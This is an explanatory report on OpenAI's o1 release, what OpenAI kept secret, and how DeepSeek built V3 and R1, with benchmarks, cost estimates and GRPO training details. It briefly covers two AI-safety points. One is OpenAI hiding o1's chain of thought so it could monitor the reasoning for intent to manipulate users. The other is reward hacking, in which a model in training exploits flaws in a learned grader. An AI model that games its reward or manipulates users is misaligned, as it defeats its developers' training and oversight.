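# DeepSeek-V3 and R1: How a Withheld AI Capability Became Freely Available

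## What OpenAI sold and what it kept back with o1, September to December 2024

DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 are large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. The Chinese company DeepSeek published V3 in December 2024 and R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 became famous mostly because of o1, a model that the American company OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had begun selling in an early version on 12 September 2024. o1 solved problems in mathematics, programming and science far better than OpenAI's previous models, but OpenAI kept secret almost everything another developer would have needed to reproduce it. R1 did about as well as o1 on several of the same tests, and anyone may download, alter and sell it.

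Those 130 days also matter for AI policy. Some policy analysts hope that the first to have a powerful AI capability can offer access to it in exchange for concessions, such as a rival's promise to follow shared safety rules. The rival's incentive to accept depends a good deal on how long it would otherwise have to wait for the capability.

### Weights, chains of thought and reinforcement learning

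A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A million tokens is about 750,000 English words. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on how developers release advanced models, defines a model's weights as the numerical parameters that determine its behaviour and capture what it has learned. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model on their own machines and train it further.

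Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model. With a closed model, the developer keeps the weights, and everyone else uses the model through a service run by the developer or a licensed host. They reach it in an app or through an API (application programming interface), which lets one company's software call on another's. A report by NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, pointed out that openness is a matter of degree. A developer can release weights, code, training data and documentation separately, so an open-weight model may still have secret training data. NTIA also noted that a developer can monitor a model for misuse much more easily through an API than when copies run elsewhere.

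A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps a model writes before its answer. Before developers trained models to write these steps, users found that prompting for them helped. *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* (Willison, 2024) traces the technique to a May 2022 research paper that told the model to think step by step. The steps help because a language model produces each token from the text so far, so it can use partial results it has already written.

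Reinforcement learning is training by trial and reward. *Scaling of Search and Learning* (Zeng, Cheng et al., 2024) describes how it applies to language models. The model is a policy, written π(a|s), which gives a probability to each possible action a in the current state s. The state is the user's question plus whatever the model has written so far. The action is the next thing it writes, which can be a single token, a step or a whole solution. The developer has the model make many attempts, rewards the good ones, and adjusts the weights to make those more probable. In mathematics, the reward can simply depend on whether the final answer is right. Stories have no single right answer to check, so the developer has to train a separate model to predict which ones people would prefer.

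Reinforcement learning barely works on an untrained model, because the model has thousands of tokens to choose from at every step. Developers therefore train a model first on huge amounts of web text, then on examples of instructions and good responses, and only then use reinforcement learning. This means a company needs a strong ordinary model before it can make a strong reasoning model, one that writes a long chain of thought before it answers.

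### The launch of 12 September 2024

OpenAI wrote in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), its main technical post for the launch, that reinforcement learning had taught o1 to catch and correct its own mistakes, break hard steps into easier ones, and change approach when the current one was failing. This meant that users waited from a few seconds to several minutes for an answer, according to developer documentation quoted by Willison, a programmer who blogs about language models. Willison disliked the word "reasoning" because it has no robust definition for such systems, but he thought it conveyed the problem OpenAI was trying to solve.

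OpenAI compared three models. GPT-4o was its flagship at the time. The company described o1-preview as an early version of the new model, and o1 itself was still unfinished. Three of the tests come up again and again in the story of R1:

- The AIME is a fifteen-question mathematics paper for the strongest American high-school students and a qualifier for the national olympiad.
- Codeforces is a website for programming contests. OpenAI simulated its contests, allowing ten submissions per problem, and computed an Elo rating, which rises as a competitor beats stronger opponents.
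- GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, with four options each, so that blind guessing scores 25%.

| Test | Scoring | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | One try | 9.3% | 44.6% | 74.4% |
| AIME 2024 | Most common of 64 answers | 13.4% | 56.7% | 83.3% |
| Codeforces | Elo (percentile among human competitors) | 808 (11th) | 1,258 (62nd) | 1,673 (89th) |
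| GPQA Diamond | One try | 50.6% | 73.3% | 77.3% |
| GPQA Diamond | Most common of 64 answers | 56.1% | 78.3% | 78.0% |

Comparing a later model with o1 requires knowing which scoring method produced the o1 figure. On the AIME, o1 averaged about 11 of the 15 questions with one try per problem, and 12.5 when the most common of 64 answers was used. The average reached 13.9 when OpenAI had the model answer each problem 1,000 times and used a learned scoring function to pick the best attempt. The claim that o1 ranked among the top 500 students in the United States rests on that last figure, though ordinary customers would not run a question 1,000 times.

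In its announcement to customers on the same day, OpenAI (2024) compared GPT-4o's 13% on the mathematics exam with 83% for "the reasoning model". The 83% was o1's score, and nobody outside OpenAI could buy o1 yet. The model on sale, o1-preview, scored 56.7% under the same 64-answer rule. The two models scored almost the same on GPQA Diamond.

The improvement was large but narrow. OpenAI recruited people with PhDs to answer the GPQA questions and reported that o1 beat them, but cautioned that this did not make the model more capable than a PhD in all respects. On one try, o1 scored 92.8% in physics and 64.7% in chemistry. When human raters compared anonymous answers, they preferred o1-preview to GPT-4o by a wide margin for coding, mathematics and data analysis, but not for some writing tasks. o1-preview could not browse the web or accept files, and OpenAI told customers that GPT-4o would be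 the better choice for many common uses in the near term. Jason Wei, an OpenAI researcher who worked on the models, acknowledged in a note reproduced by Willison that it was not easy to find questions where GPT-4o fails, o1 succeeds, and the person asking can tell.

### Prices, dates and the early announcement of o3

ChatGPT subscribers on the paid Plus and Team plans got o1-preview on launch day, limited to 30 messages a week. OpenAI raised the limit to 50 five days later. Developers could use the model through the API only if they had been customers for more than 30 days and had spent at least $1,000. They paid $15 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens. GPT-4o cost $5 and $15, according to *OpenAI Forges Chains of Thought*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. OpenAI also sold o1-mini, a smaller model that was good at coding and cost 80% less than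 o1-preview.

OpenAI released the full o1 in ChatGPT on 5 December 2024, together with a new subscription, ChatGPT Pro. Pro cost $200 a month (Metz, *OpenAI just added a new Pro subscription for ChatGPT*, 2024), ten times the price of the Plus plan (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT Pro plan with reasoning-optimized o1 pro mode LLM*, 2024). All paying users got the full o1 (McKay, *OpenAI Launches $200 Monthly ChatGPT Pro Plan, Targeting Power Users*), but Pro subscribers also got unlimited use and "o1 pro mode", a version that used more computing power on each question. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pro* presented reliability as o1 pro mode's main strength, and tested it by counting a question as solved only if the model answered correctly in four out of four attempts.

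Developers had to wait until 17 December, and again OpenAI admitted only those in its highest spending tier. The price, which SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI makes the full version of its o1 reasoning model available* (2024) reported, matched that of o1-preview: $15 and $60. But the new version used on average 60% fewer tokens for its reasoning, so the same question usually cost less. OpenAI reported that it scored 79.2% on the 2024 AIME with one try, against 42.0% for o1-preview. (In September the company had put o1-preview at 44.6%, so a difference of two or three points on this exam means very little.)

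OpenAI's lead over R1 was 130 days counting from the release of o1-preview, or 46 days counting from the day customers could first use the model behind the headline scores.

On 20 December, 99 days after o1-preview, OpenAI announced its next model, o3, without releasing it. Willison (2024), in *Live blog*, recorded o3's results from the broadcast as 96.7% on the 2024 AIME, 87.7% on GPQA Diamond and a Codeforces rating of 2,727. On ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, o3 scored between 75.7% and 87.5% depending on how much computing it used, while o1's best result was 32%. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company planned to launch the smaller o3-mini around the end of January 2025 and the full model shortly after.

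Until then, only outside researchers whom OpenAI picked for safety testing would have access. Researchers had until 10 January to apply, according to OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing*. Under the *Early Access Terms* (2024), those chosen could use the models only for safety research, could not share their access, and could lose it. For a few weeks, o3 was a clear case of a withheld capability, because OpenAI had published its scores and almost nothing else.

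### What OpenAI kept back

With o1 the withholding had several parts, and a competitor would have had to get round each of them in a different way.

OpenAI did not release o1's weights or disclose its size or architecture. Every question to the model went through a service that OpenAI or a licensed host controlled, so OpenAI could count, charge for and refuse questions. An outsider could avoid this control only by stealing the weights or training an equally good model.

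OpenAI also kept the training method secret, apart from its general character. Jerry Tworek, who led the research, told a reporter that o1 came from a completely new optimisation algorithm and a new dataset made for the purpose. Futurism repeated the remark, which gave rivals almost no technical detail. Friedland (2024), writing for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, noted that OpenAI had published little about the method. Friedland wrote that observers thought the company had trained the model on step-by-step reasoning written by people, extrapolating from a 2023 paper in which OpenAI researchers rewarded a model for each correct step in a mathematical solution and not only for the final answer. Zeng and colleagues, at Fudan University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, guessed instead that the method centred on search, in which the model explores many partial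 solutions and learns from the best, much as the Go program AlphaGo Zero did. OpenAI's launch posts confirmed neither account.

OpenAI annoyed users most by hiding o1's chain of thought and showing a summary written by a model instead. Its argument was partly about safety, because it wanted to check the reasoning for signs of, say, an intention to manipulate the user. It argued that this would work only if the model wrote freely, so it could not train the reasoning to comply with its policies, and it did not want to show customers reasoning without that training. But OpenAI's post also listed user experience and "competitive advantage" as factors. Willison took "competitive advantage" to mean that OpenAI did not want other developers to train their models on reasoning it had paid to produce. That reading is sensible, because training one model on another's outputs, known as distillation,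 is much cheaper than working out how to produce such outputs, and long worked solutions are very good material for it.

Both motives can be real, and the safety argument would apply even to a company with no competitors. Still, customers were paying for text they could not read. OpenAI charged for the hidden tokens at the output price of $60 per million and advised developers to set aside about 25,000 of them for questions that needed the new model. A question that used the whole allowance cost $1.50 in hidden tokens. Futurism reported that some users who tried to get the model to reveal its reasoning received emails warning that they might lose access.

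OpenAI also limited who could use o1. People on the free plan did not get o1-preview, though OpenAI said it planned to give them o1-mini. The US and UK governments' AI Safety Institutes had early access to a research version under formal agreements with the company.

OpenAI did not sell o1 in every country. It served more than 160 countries in mid-2024, but mainland China and Hong Kong were not among them, as Chen reported in the *South China Morning Post*. Users there reached ChatGPT through virtual private networks or third-party apps, and developers sent their API traffic through proxy servers abroad. In June 2024 OpenAI told these developers that it would block them, and the block took effect on 9 July, two months before o1's release. China had also long blocked the ChatGPT app, according to GZERO Media's *OpenAI blocks access in China*. In June 2026 OpenAI still left China, Hong Kong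 and Russia off its list of supported places.

A country block is the easiest of these barriers to get around, and a determined user in Shanghai could probably have put questions to o1. That user would have received answers and summaries of the model's reasoning, but none of the workarounds gave access to the weights, the method or the raw reasoning.

### What the launch gave away

To sell o1's reasoning ability, OpenAI had to demonstrate it, and in September 2024 it had strong reasons to do so well. *OpenAI releases o1 model with human-like reasoning* (Metz, 2024) reported that the company was trying to raise billions of dollars and that Anthropic and Google were advertising reasoning skills of their own. The launch post therefore showed every competitor that large-scale reinforcement learning on chains of thought works.

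OpenAI also published two charts showing how o1's accuracy on the AIME scaled. Accuracy rose with the computing used for reinforcement learning and with the computing used for each answer. OpenAI added that the limits on scaling this approach differed substantially from those on pre-training, the expensive first stage in which a model learns from web text. A laboratory that read the post carefully would have learned that it could improve its models by putting computing into this approach as well as pre-training, and that OpenAI had not yet reached the limit of those gains.

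The programming results showed the same pattern. OpenAI trained a version of o1 further on programming and tested it on the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for high-school students, under the human contestants' limits of ten hours in total and 50 submissions per problem. Choosing its submissions with tests and a scoring function earned it 213 points, compared with the average of 156 it would have earned by submitting candidate programs at random. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored above the gold medal threshold without any selection.

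OpenAI also published o1-preview's chain of thought on several hard problems to illustrate the launch, including a cipher, a coding task and a chemistry calculation. Zeng and colleagues identified six habits in these examples: analysing the problem, splitting it up, working through the parts, proposing alternatives, checking, and correcting. They discussed how a developer could get another model to do each of these, by prompting or by training on examples.

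A team led from Shanghai Jiao Tong University began trying to replicate o1 on the day of its launch and published its first progress report, *O1 Replication Journey* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2024), within a month. The team complained that o1's implementation, training data and even complete outputs were "shrouded in mystery". The researchers, who said they were not trying to equal o1, trained a small open-weight DeepSeek model on solutions that kept the wrong turns and backtracking, where the usual practice was to show only the direct route to the answer. After training on 327 such examples, the model scored about 8 percentage points higher on a set of 500 mathematics problems than the same model did after conventional training.

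By November, *O1 Replication Journey -- Part 2* (2024), a follow-up from the same project, had compared half a dozen attempts to reproduce o1, including DeepSeek's R1-Lite. Willison had predicted on the day o1 launched that open-weight developers would start to replicate some of the results.

The launch post did not give enough detail to reproduce o1. Researchers who tried to reconstruct the method in the autumn of 2024 made incompatible guesses, each of which would have taken a great deal of computing to test at full scale. But a laboratory now knew that the result was achievable, and roughly by what means, so it could justify spending money on several guesses at once. Before 12 September, it would have risked that money without knowing whether there was anything to find.

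### When a lead can be bargained with

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them, and in return the treaty's members undertook to share civil nuclear technology. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, by Clare, Manning and Dennis, describes a similar bargain for AI, in which a leading state makes access to AI's benefits conditional on common rules of governance. A lead is useful in such a bargain only if the other side wants the capability, cannot get it elsewhere, and trusts the supplier to deliver it.

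o1 was clearly attractive to governments and companies that care about mathematics, software and science, since research groups in China quickly set about reproducing it. For most everyday purposes GPT-4o did as well or better, so o1 would have mattered less to a country that mainly wanted a good general assistant.

Trust was harder to establish, because a supplier that keeps the weights can cut off a customer. This makes conditional access enforceable, but it also leaves the buyer dependent on the supplier's goodwill for as long as the deal lasts. Clare and colleagues list this dependence among the drawbacks of benefit sharing for states that want to develop their own technology, and remark that the leading states may see it as an advantage. In June 2024, for example, OpenAI gave Chinese developers using its API about two weeks' notice that it would cut them off. It was enforcing an existing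 policy, so the developers could hardly claim that it had broken a promise, but the risk of building a business on its API was much the same.

Alibaba and the start-up Zhipu AI responded to the notice by inviting the developers to switch to their own models, as BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported. Clare and colleagues note that a benefit-sharing scheme may be redundant if the technology spreads through the market anyway, as ordinary chatbots already had. In September 2024, however, OpenAI could fairly claim that nobody else was selling a reasoning model like o1. By 20 December, Alibaba's Qwen team, DeepSeek and Google had all released reasoning models, and a government weighing an offer of access to o1 would have had to ask how many months' head start it would gain.

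## DeepSeek-V3 and its $5.6 million training figure, December 2024

DeepSeek published V3, the ordinary model it would later build R1 on, on 26 December 2024, six days after OpenAI announced o3. V3 competed with GPT-4o, not o1. Along with the weights, the company released a free chat website and an unusually detailed account of its methods, the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024).

The DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report is best known for its training cost figure of $5.576 million. When R1 came out a month later, headlines rounded the figure to $6 million, and commentators compared it with the billions that American companies were spending. The figure is probably accurate for what it measures, but it covers much less than the headlines implied.

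### The hedge fund behind DeepSeek

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that used AI in its trading. According to *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, High-Flyer bought 10,000 Nvidia A100s in 2021, before the US government restricted their export. A100s are GPUs, the processors that do most of the arithmetic in AI. High-Flyer spun DeepSeek off in May 2023 and paid for it alone, because outside investors saw no business model.

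In early 2025 the two companies still shared staff and computers. Patel and colleagues put DeepSeek at about 150 employees, all recruited in China, and mention job adverts that promised unlimited use of tens of thousands of GPUs. *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*, an article in the AI research newsletter Interconnects, counts 139 technical authors on V3's technical report. So DeepSeek was small, but it began V3 with a large stock of chips and several years of experience using them.

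### How V3 saves computing

V3 passes text through 61 layers. In each layer, an attention step lets each token draw on the tokens before it, and then a neural network processes each token separately. These networks hold most of the model's parameters. A conventional "dense" model uses all its parameters on every token, so a model twice the size needs about twice the arithmetic.

DeepSeek used a mixture of experts instead. In 58 of the 61 layers, it replaced the second network with 257 smaller ones, called experts. One expert processes every token, and the model scores the other 256 on how well they suit the token and uses the best eight. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them on any one token. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by DeepSeek's engineers, gives a training figure of about 250 billion operations per token, compared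 with 2,448 billion for Llama 3.1 405B, a dense open-weight model from Meta.

A mixture of experts trains badly if a few experts get most of the tokens, because the others learn little and the chips that hold them sit idle. Developers usually add a penalty for imbalance to the training objective, but a penalty strong enough to balance the load also makes the model worse. DeepSeek gave each expert an adjustable bias, b, and chose the eight experts with the highest s + b for each token, where s is the suitability score. After each training step it lowered b a little for overloaded experts and raised it for underused ones. The bias affects only which experts get the token, not how much their outputs count. In a trial, a model with 229 billion parameters scored 74.5% on school mathematics problems when trained with the bias, compared with 70.7% when trained with the usual penalty.

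The main resource attention uses is memory. To write the next token, a model needs two lists of numbers for every earlier token, a key and a value, which it stores to avoid recomputing them. In V3, a full-size key and value would take up 32,768 numbers per token in every layer. DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention, introduced with V2 earlier in 2024, instead stores a compressed list of 512 numbers, plus 64 that encode the token's position, and reconstructs the rest when needed. At two bytes per number, over 61 layers, this takes about 70 kilobytes per token. Llama 3.1 405B needs 516 kilobytes, even though it also uses a memory-saving method.

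The compression requires extra arithmetic. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1*, an analysis by a research group that tracks AI trends, estimated that V3's attention needs as much arithmetic as the rest of the model once a text passes about 5,000 tokens. Meta's Llama 3 70B reaches that point only at about 50,000. Compressed attention mainly makes V3 cheap to run and explains little of the training figure.

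DeepSeek also reduced the cost of training V3 by doing most of the multiplications in 8 bits instead of the usual 16, which in theory doubles the speed of the same chip and also saves memory. But an 8-bit number can take at most 256 different values, so if one scale has to cover a whole table of numbers, a single very large entry leaves the rest crudely rounded. To limit this, DeepSeek gave each group of 128 intermediate results, and each 128-by-128 block of weights, its own scale.

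DeepSeek also had to correct for the chip, which kept only about 14 bits of precision when adding up 8-bit products. In a test on random matrices the resulting error reached nearly 2%, so DeepSeek moved the running total into 32-bit storage after every 128 additions. It kept the most sensitive calculations, including attention, at higher precision. On smaller models trained for about a trillion tokens, the prediction error stayed within 0.25% of the 16-bit result. Patel and colleagues remark that leading American laboratories had been training in 8 bits for some time, so DeepSeek was new in doing it for a large open-weight model and publishing the details.

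An ordinary model learns to predict the next token at each position in a text. DeepSeek also trained V3 to predict the token after that, using a small added module, so the same text gives the model more to learn from. In a trial, this raised the score on a coding test from 44.5% to 53.7% but lowered a general-knowledge score from 67.5% to 66.6%. Anyone running the finished model can drop the module or use it to draft tokens for the main model to check. The drafts are right 80% to 90% of the time, and using them makes V3 write about 1.8 times as fast.

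### The H800 chip

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made to comply with US export rules. The H800 does AI arithmetic as fast as the H100, but Nvidia cut the speed of the links between chips in the same server from 900 gigabytes per second to 400. The US government's 2022 rules allowed H800 exports to China, but it banned them in October 2023. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which competes with DeepSeek, wrote in his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that DeepSeek's H800s had probably shipped before the ban.

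Slow links are a particular problem for a mixture-of-experts model, because the experts sit on different chips and almost every token has to travel to its eight experts and back in each of 58 layers. DeepSeek spread each layer's experts over 64 chips in eight servers. Links inside a server carried about 160 gigabytes per second in each direction in practice, while the network between servers carried at most 50 per chip. Epoch AI calculated that if all the traffic used the slower network, sending the tokens to their experts would take about eleven days. With the return trips and the second pass that training requires, communication could easily have taken longer than the entire 55-day run.

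DeepSeek responded partly by changing the model so that each token went to experts in no more than four servers. It sent one copy to each server over the slow network, and faster links inside the server passed it on. The engineers also wrote a scheduling method, DualPipe, which keeps the chips calculating on one piece of work while the data for another is in transit. They set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip just to move data. They avoided the common technique of splitting single calculations across several chips, which depends on fast links.

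Epoch AI estimated that the chips still ran at only about 23% of their rated speed, assuming the plug-in card version of the H800. Zhao and colleagues describe the faster version, which mounts directly on a server board, so the true share was probably lower. Epoch AI thought the real puzzle was why V3's training cost so much, given how little arithmetic the design requires.

Zhao and colleagues designed a network that could in theory connect 16,384 chips, but said "policy and regulatory constraints" also limited their cluster to just over 2,000. The newsletter Interconnects suspected that DeepSeek had many more GPUs but kept them elsewhere or lacked the networking equipment to use them together.

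### V3 against GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet

DeepSeek compared V3 with the May 2024 version of GPT-4o and the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Test | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 39.2% | 9.3% | 16.0% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 90.2% | 74.6% | 78.3% |
| Codeforces (percentile among human competitors) | 51.6 | 23.6 | 20.3 |
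| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 59.1% | 49.9% | 65.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing bugs in real software) | 42.0% | 38.8% | 50.8% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 24.9% | 38.2% | 28.4% |

DeepSeek ran these tests itself, but there is little reason to suspect it of testing its rivals unfairly, because its results for GPT-4o nearly match those OpenAI had published in September. Both companies reported 9.3% on the AIME, and on GPQA Diamond DeepSeek reported 49.9% and OpenAI 50.6%.

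V3 was well ahead in mathematics and programming contests, but behind Claude on software repair and science questions and behind GPT-4o on simple factual questions. Its AIME score is oddly high for a model that does not reason at length, and only a few points below o1-preview's. One likely reason is that DeepSeek had used an internal version of R1 to write solutions to mathematics, coding and logic problems. The solutions were accurate but long-winded, so DeepSeek trained intermediate models to combine their accuracy with a more concise style, and used the best of the resulting answers to train V3. Some of the ability that OpenAI was selling as o1 had therefore already reached an open-weight model in December, before R1 was released.

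Interconnects' writer used V3 for everyday work for a week and found it very capable but less enjoyable than Claude or ChatGPT. Amodei wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet remained much better at real-world coding. He was praising his company's product, but the SWE-bench result in DeepSeek's report supports his claim. Patel and colleagues fairly noted that GPT-4o was seven months old by then, which is a long time in AI.

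### Rebuilding the $5.576 million

DeepSeek counted its costs in GPU hours, where one GPU hour is one hour's use of one chip. DeepSeek's 2,048 H800 chips took 3.7 days to train V3 on a trillion tokens, or about 180,000 GPU hours (2,048 × 24 × 3.7). V3 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the main stage took 2.664 million GPU hours. DeepSeek added the hours for two smaller stages and multiplied the total by $2, its assumed price for renting an H800 for an hour.

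| Stage | GPU hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| Extending the text V3 can handle from 4,000 tokens to 128,000 | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| Post-training on examples and by reinforcement learning | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |

The rent used to calculate the $5.6 million is notional, as Patel and colleagues believe that DeepSeek mostly runs its own data centres. DeepSeek said the total covered "only the official training of DeepSeek-V3" and left out "the costs associated with prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". (An ablation experiment removes or changes one component to see what it contributes.) The total also excludes salaries and the cost of developing the R1 model that wrote some of V3's training examples. DeepSeek later put the cost of the extra training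 that turned V3 into R1 at $294,000, according to TechSpot's *In rare disclosure, DeepSeek claims R1 model training cost just $294K*.

The total surprised people who knew what similar models had needed. Willison quoted the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who noted that Llama 3.1 405B had taken 30.8 million GPU hours, about eleven times as many as DeepSeek-V3, and seemed to be the weaker model. Meta had trained it on about the same amount of text. DeepSeek-V3's mixture-of-experts design accounts for most of the difference, since Llama needs nearly ten times as many operations per token.

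Epoch AI checked whether 2.8 million GPU-hours was plausible for a model of this design, using the rule of thumb that training takes six operations per active parameter per token. For 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, that gives roughly 3 × 10^24 operations, which the cluster could complete in the stated time even at its low efficiency. Epoch AI found no evidence that DeepSeek had understated its costs, and thought the reported numbers were, if anything, high.

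Press (2025), in *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics*, made a similar check from general formulas for language models. A model with L layers that represents each token by d numbers and trains on passages of n tokens needs about L × (36d² + 6nd) operations per training token. Press used V3's 61 layers, d = 7,168 and n = 32,000, which gives 2.9 × 10^24 operations for 14.8 trillion tokens. On chips that sustain 300 trillion operations a second and cost $10,000 a year, that is about 2.5 million GPU hours, or $2.9 million. The hours are close to DeepSeek's figure, but the cost is about half, mainly because $10,000 a year is only $1.14 an hour.

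The agreement, which Press called remarkably good, is partly luck. DeepSeek reported pre-training on passages of at most 4,000 tokens, and with n = 4,000 the formula gives only 1.8 × 10^24. Press also counts a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation, while Epoch AI's rule counts them as two, so their matching totals do not measure quite the same thing. Even so, both calculations are within a factor of two of the reported hours, which makes a large hidden training bill unlikely. The token count is the weak point because, as Amodei noted, outsiders can verify the size of the model but not how much text DeepSeek trained it on.

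### What DeepSeek spent altogether

Estimates of the full cost run from tens of millions of dollars to more than two billion, largely because they answer different questions.

The cost of developing V3 alone would include experiments, since developers test ideas on many small models before they risk a full-size run. Interconnects guessed that these experiments used two to four times the computing in DeepSeek's report, which would add $11 million to $22 million at the same $2 an hour. Using companies' disclosed spending, Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that the final runs that produced released models took 9.6% of the research computing budget at OpenAI, and 12.3% and 22.6% at the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax. If DeepSeek's share was in that range, its $5.6 million of final training would imply $25 million to $58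 million of research computing in all. This is a loose inference from three companies, but it roughly agrees with Interconnects' guess.

Interconnects estimated that running DeepSeek for a year, including staff, cost closer to $500 million. Patel and colleagues estimated that the company had access to about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, including roughly 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. They put the total cost of its servers at about $1.6 billion, with another $944 million to operate them. Amodei repeated the 50,000 figure, though he said nobody could be certain the report was true, and valued the chips at around $1 billion. He concluded that DeepSeek's total spending was not vastly different from that of American AI companies.

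The $5.6 million figure doesn't cover the cost of building DeepSeek, but these larger numbers overstate the cost of V3, because High-Flyer also used the chips for trading and DeepSeek used them to serve customers and build other models. Still, a company starting from nothing in 2024 would have needed much of that equipment and experience to make V3, and $5.6 million would not have been enough.

### Whether V3 was ahead of the trend

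Amodei accepted DeepSeek's figure and argued that it was normal. He disclosed that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's" to train, nine to twelve months before he wrote. He guessed that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls about fourfold a year, so a model as good as Sonnet or GPT-4o should have cost a quarter to a third as much to train by the end of 2024. He judged V3 to be worse than those models, by a margin equivalent to halving the training budget. He therefore expected a model like V3 to cost about an eighth as much as its American rivals. Eight times $5.6 million is about $45 million, which is roughly in line with his figure for Sonnet.

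The argument depends heavily on the fourfold rate. In 2020 Amodei's own team published an estimate of 1.68-fold a year, which counted better algorithms but not better hardware, and he thought progress had sped up since. At the older rate, with the same allowance for quality, the expected saving would be only about threefold, and V3 would look well ahead of the trend. Patel and colleagues also cite estimates of about fourfold. But Amodei was writing to defend US export controls, and a cheap Chinese model was awkward for his case.

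Amodei called V3 "the real innovation" and R1 much less interesting, and credited DeepSeek with real advances in attention memory and mixture of experts. He also thought it significant that a Chinese company was the first to demonstrate the expected fall in costs. He estimated that V3 came close to American models seven to ten months older. Epoch AI put DeepSeek about six months behind the leading American laboratories in software efficiency. Even people who thought the $5.6 million figure had misled the public therefore believed the gap was less than a year.

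Companies that follow the leaders may also spend less, because much of a leader's spending goes on finding out which ideas work, and followers can skip many of those experiments, according to Denain and Wu. If so, followers should spend a larger share of their budgets on final training runs. MiniMax fits this prediction but Z.ai does not, and Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive. DeepSeek gave later developers the same kind of saving by publishing V3's methods in such detail. Interconnects argued that the report was more valuable than the weights, because V3 was too large for most people to run themselves, and predicted that within a few years anyone could train a model of V3's quality for about $5.5 million.

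DeepSeek's own costs rose. High-Flyer's money was enough until June 2026, when the company raised about $7.4 billion in its first outside funding, according to Li's *Inside DeepSeek's US$7.4 billion funding raise* (2026). A second round in October raised 105.5 billion yuan (about $15.8 billion), according to unnamed sources cited in TMTPost's *DeepSeek千亿融资曝光*. The company wanted the money for model training, computing infrastructure and hiring, according to Global Times' *DeepSeek plans to raise $15b in new funding round* (2026).

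## How DeepSeek-R1 matched o1 and was given away, January 2025

DeepSeek made R1, a reasoning model, by applying reinforcement learning to V3-Base, the version of V3 that had been pre-trained but not yet trained to follow instructions. The company released a smaller preview in November 2024 (*DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning*, DeepLearning.AI) and the full model on 20 January 2025, with a paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). DeepSeek's engineers expanded the paper for the journal *Nature* that September.

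### Rewarding only the answer

DeepSeek began with an experimental model, R1-Zero, to see how far reinforcement learning could go without examples of reasoning to copy. Guo and colleagues skipped the standard fine-tuning on good responses because they suspected that human solutions, which usually leave out the checking and second thoughts, would narrow what the model tried.

Every question needed an answer that a program could check. DeepSeek assembled about 26,000 mathematics problems, 17,000 programming-contest problems, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles. For mathematics, the program compared the model's final answer with a reference answer, and for programming, it ran the model's code against a set of tests. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because it had no reliable way to grade them.

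The prompt instructed the model to write its reasoning between one pair of markers and its answer between another. The reward gave equal weight to a correct answer and to following this format. It did not depend on the quality of the reasoning, so nonsensical reasoning that ended in the right answer earned as much as a careful derivation.

Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek avoided training a second model to grade the reasoning because a model in training tends to find flaws in such a grader and exploit them, a problem known as reward hacking.

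### How GRPO works

The training algorithm was group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which DeepSeek had developed in 2024. The model answers the same question several times, and GRPO compares each answer with the rest of its group. For an answer with reward r, it computes an advantage, A:

A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose the model answers a question four times and gets it right once. The right answer earns a reward of 1 and the others earn 0. If all four follow the format, the format reward adds the same amount to each and cancels out. The mean is 0.25, and the standard deviation is √((0.75² + 3 × 0.25²)/4), or about 0.433. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation, which gives about +1.73 for the right answer and −0.58 for each wrong one. Training then makes the right answer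 more probable and the wrong ones less probable, in proportion to these advantages.

DeepSeek used 16 answers per question. If only one is right, that answer gets an advantage of +3.87, but if 15 are right, each right answer gets only +0.26. A correct answer therefore changes the model more on a hard problem than on an easy one. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question.

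For this reason, the starting model has to be good enough to find the right answer sometimes. Kambhampati, a computer scientist who reviewed the *Nature* paper, said in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* that if the right answer is among a model's 15 or so most likely guesses, training can move it to the top. DeepSeek's early failures fit this explanation. Guo and colleagues tried the method on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters and saw no meaningful improvement on the AIME. The small models' answers became repetitive as they grew longer. The method worked once DeepSeek moved to models with 32 billion parameters or more.

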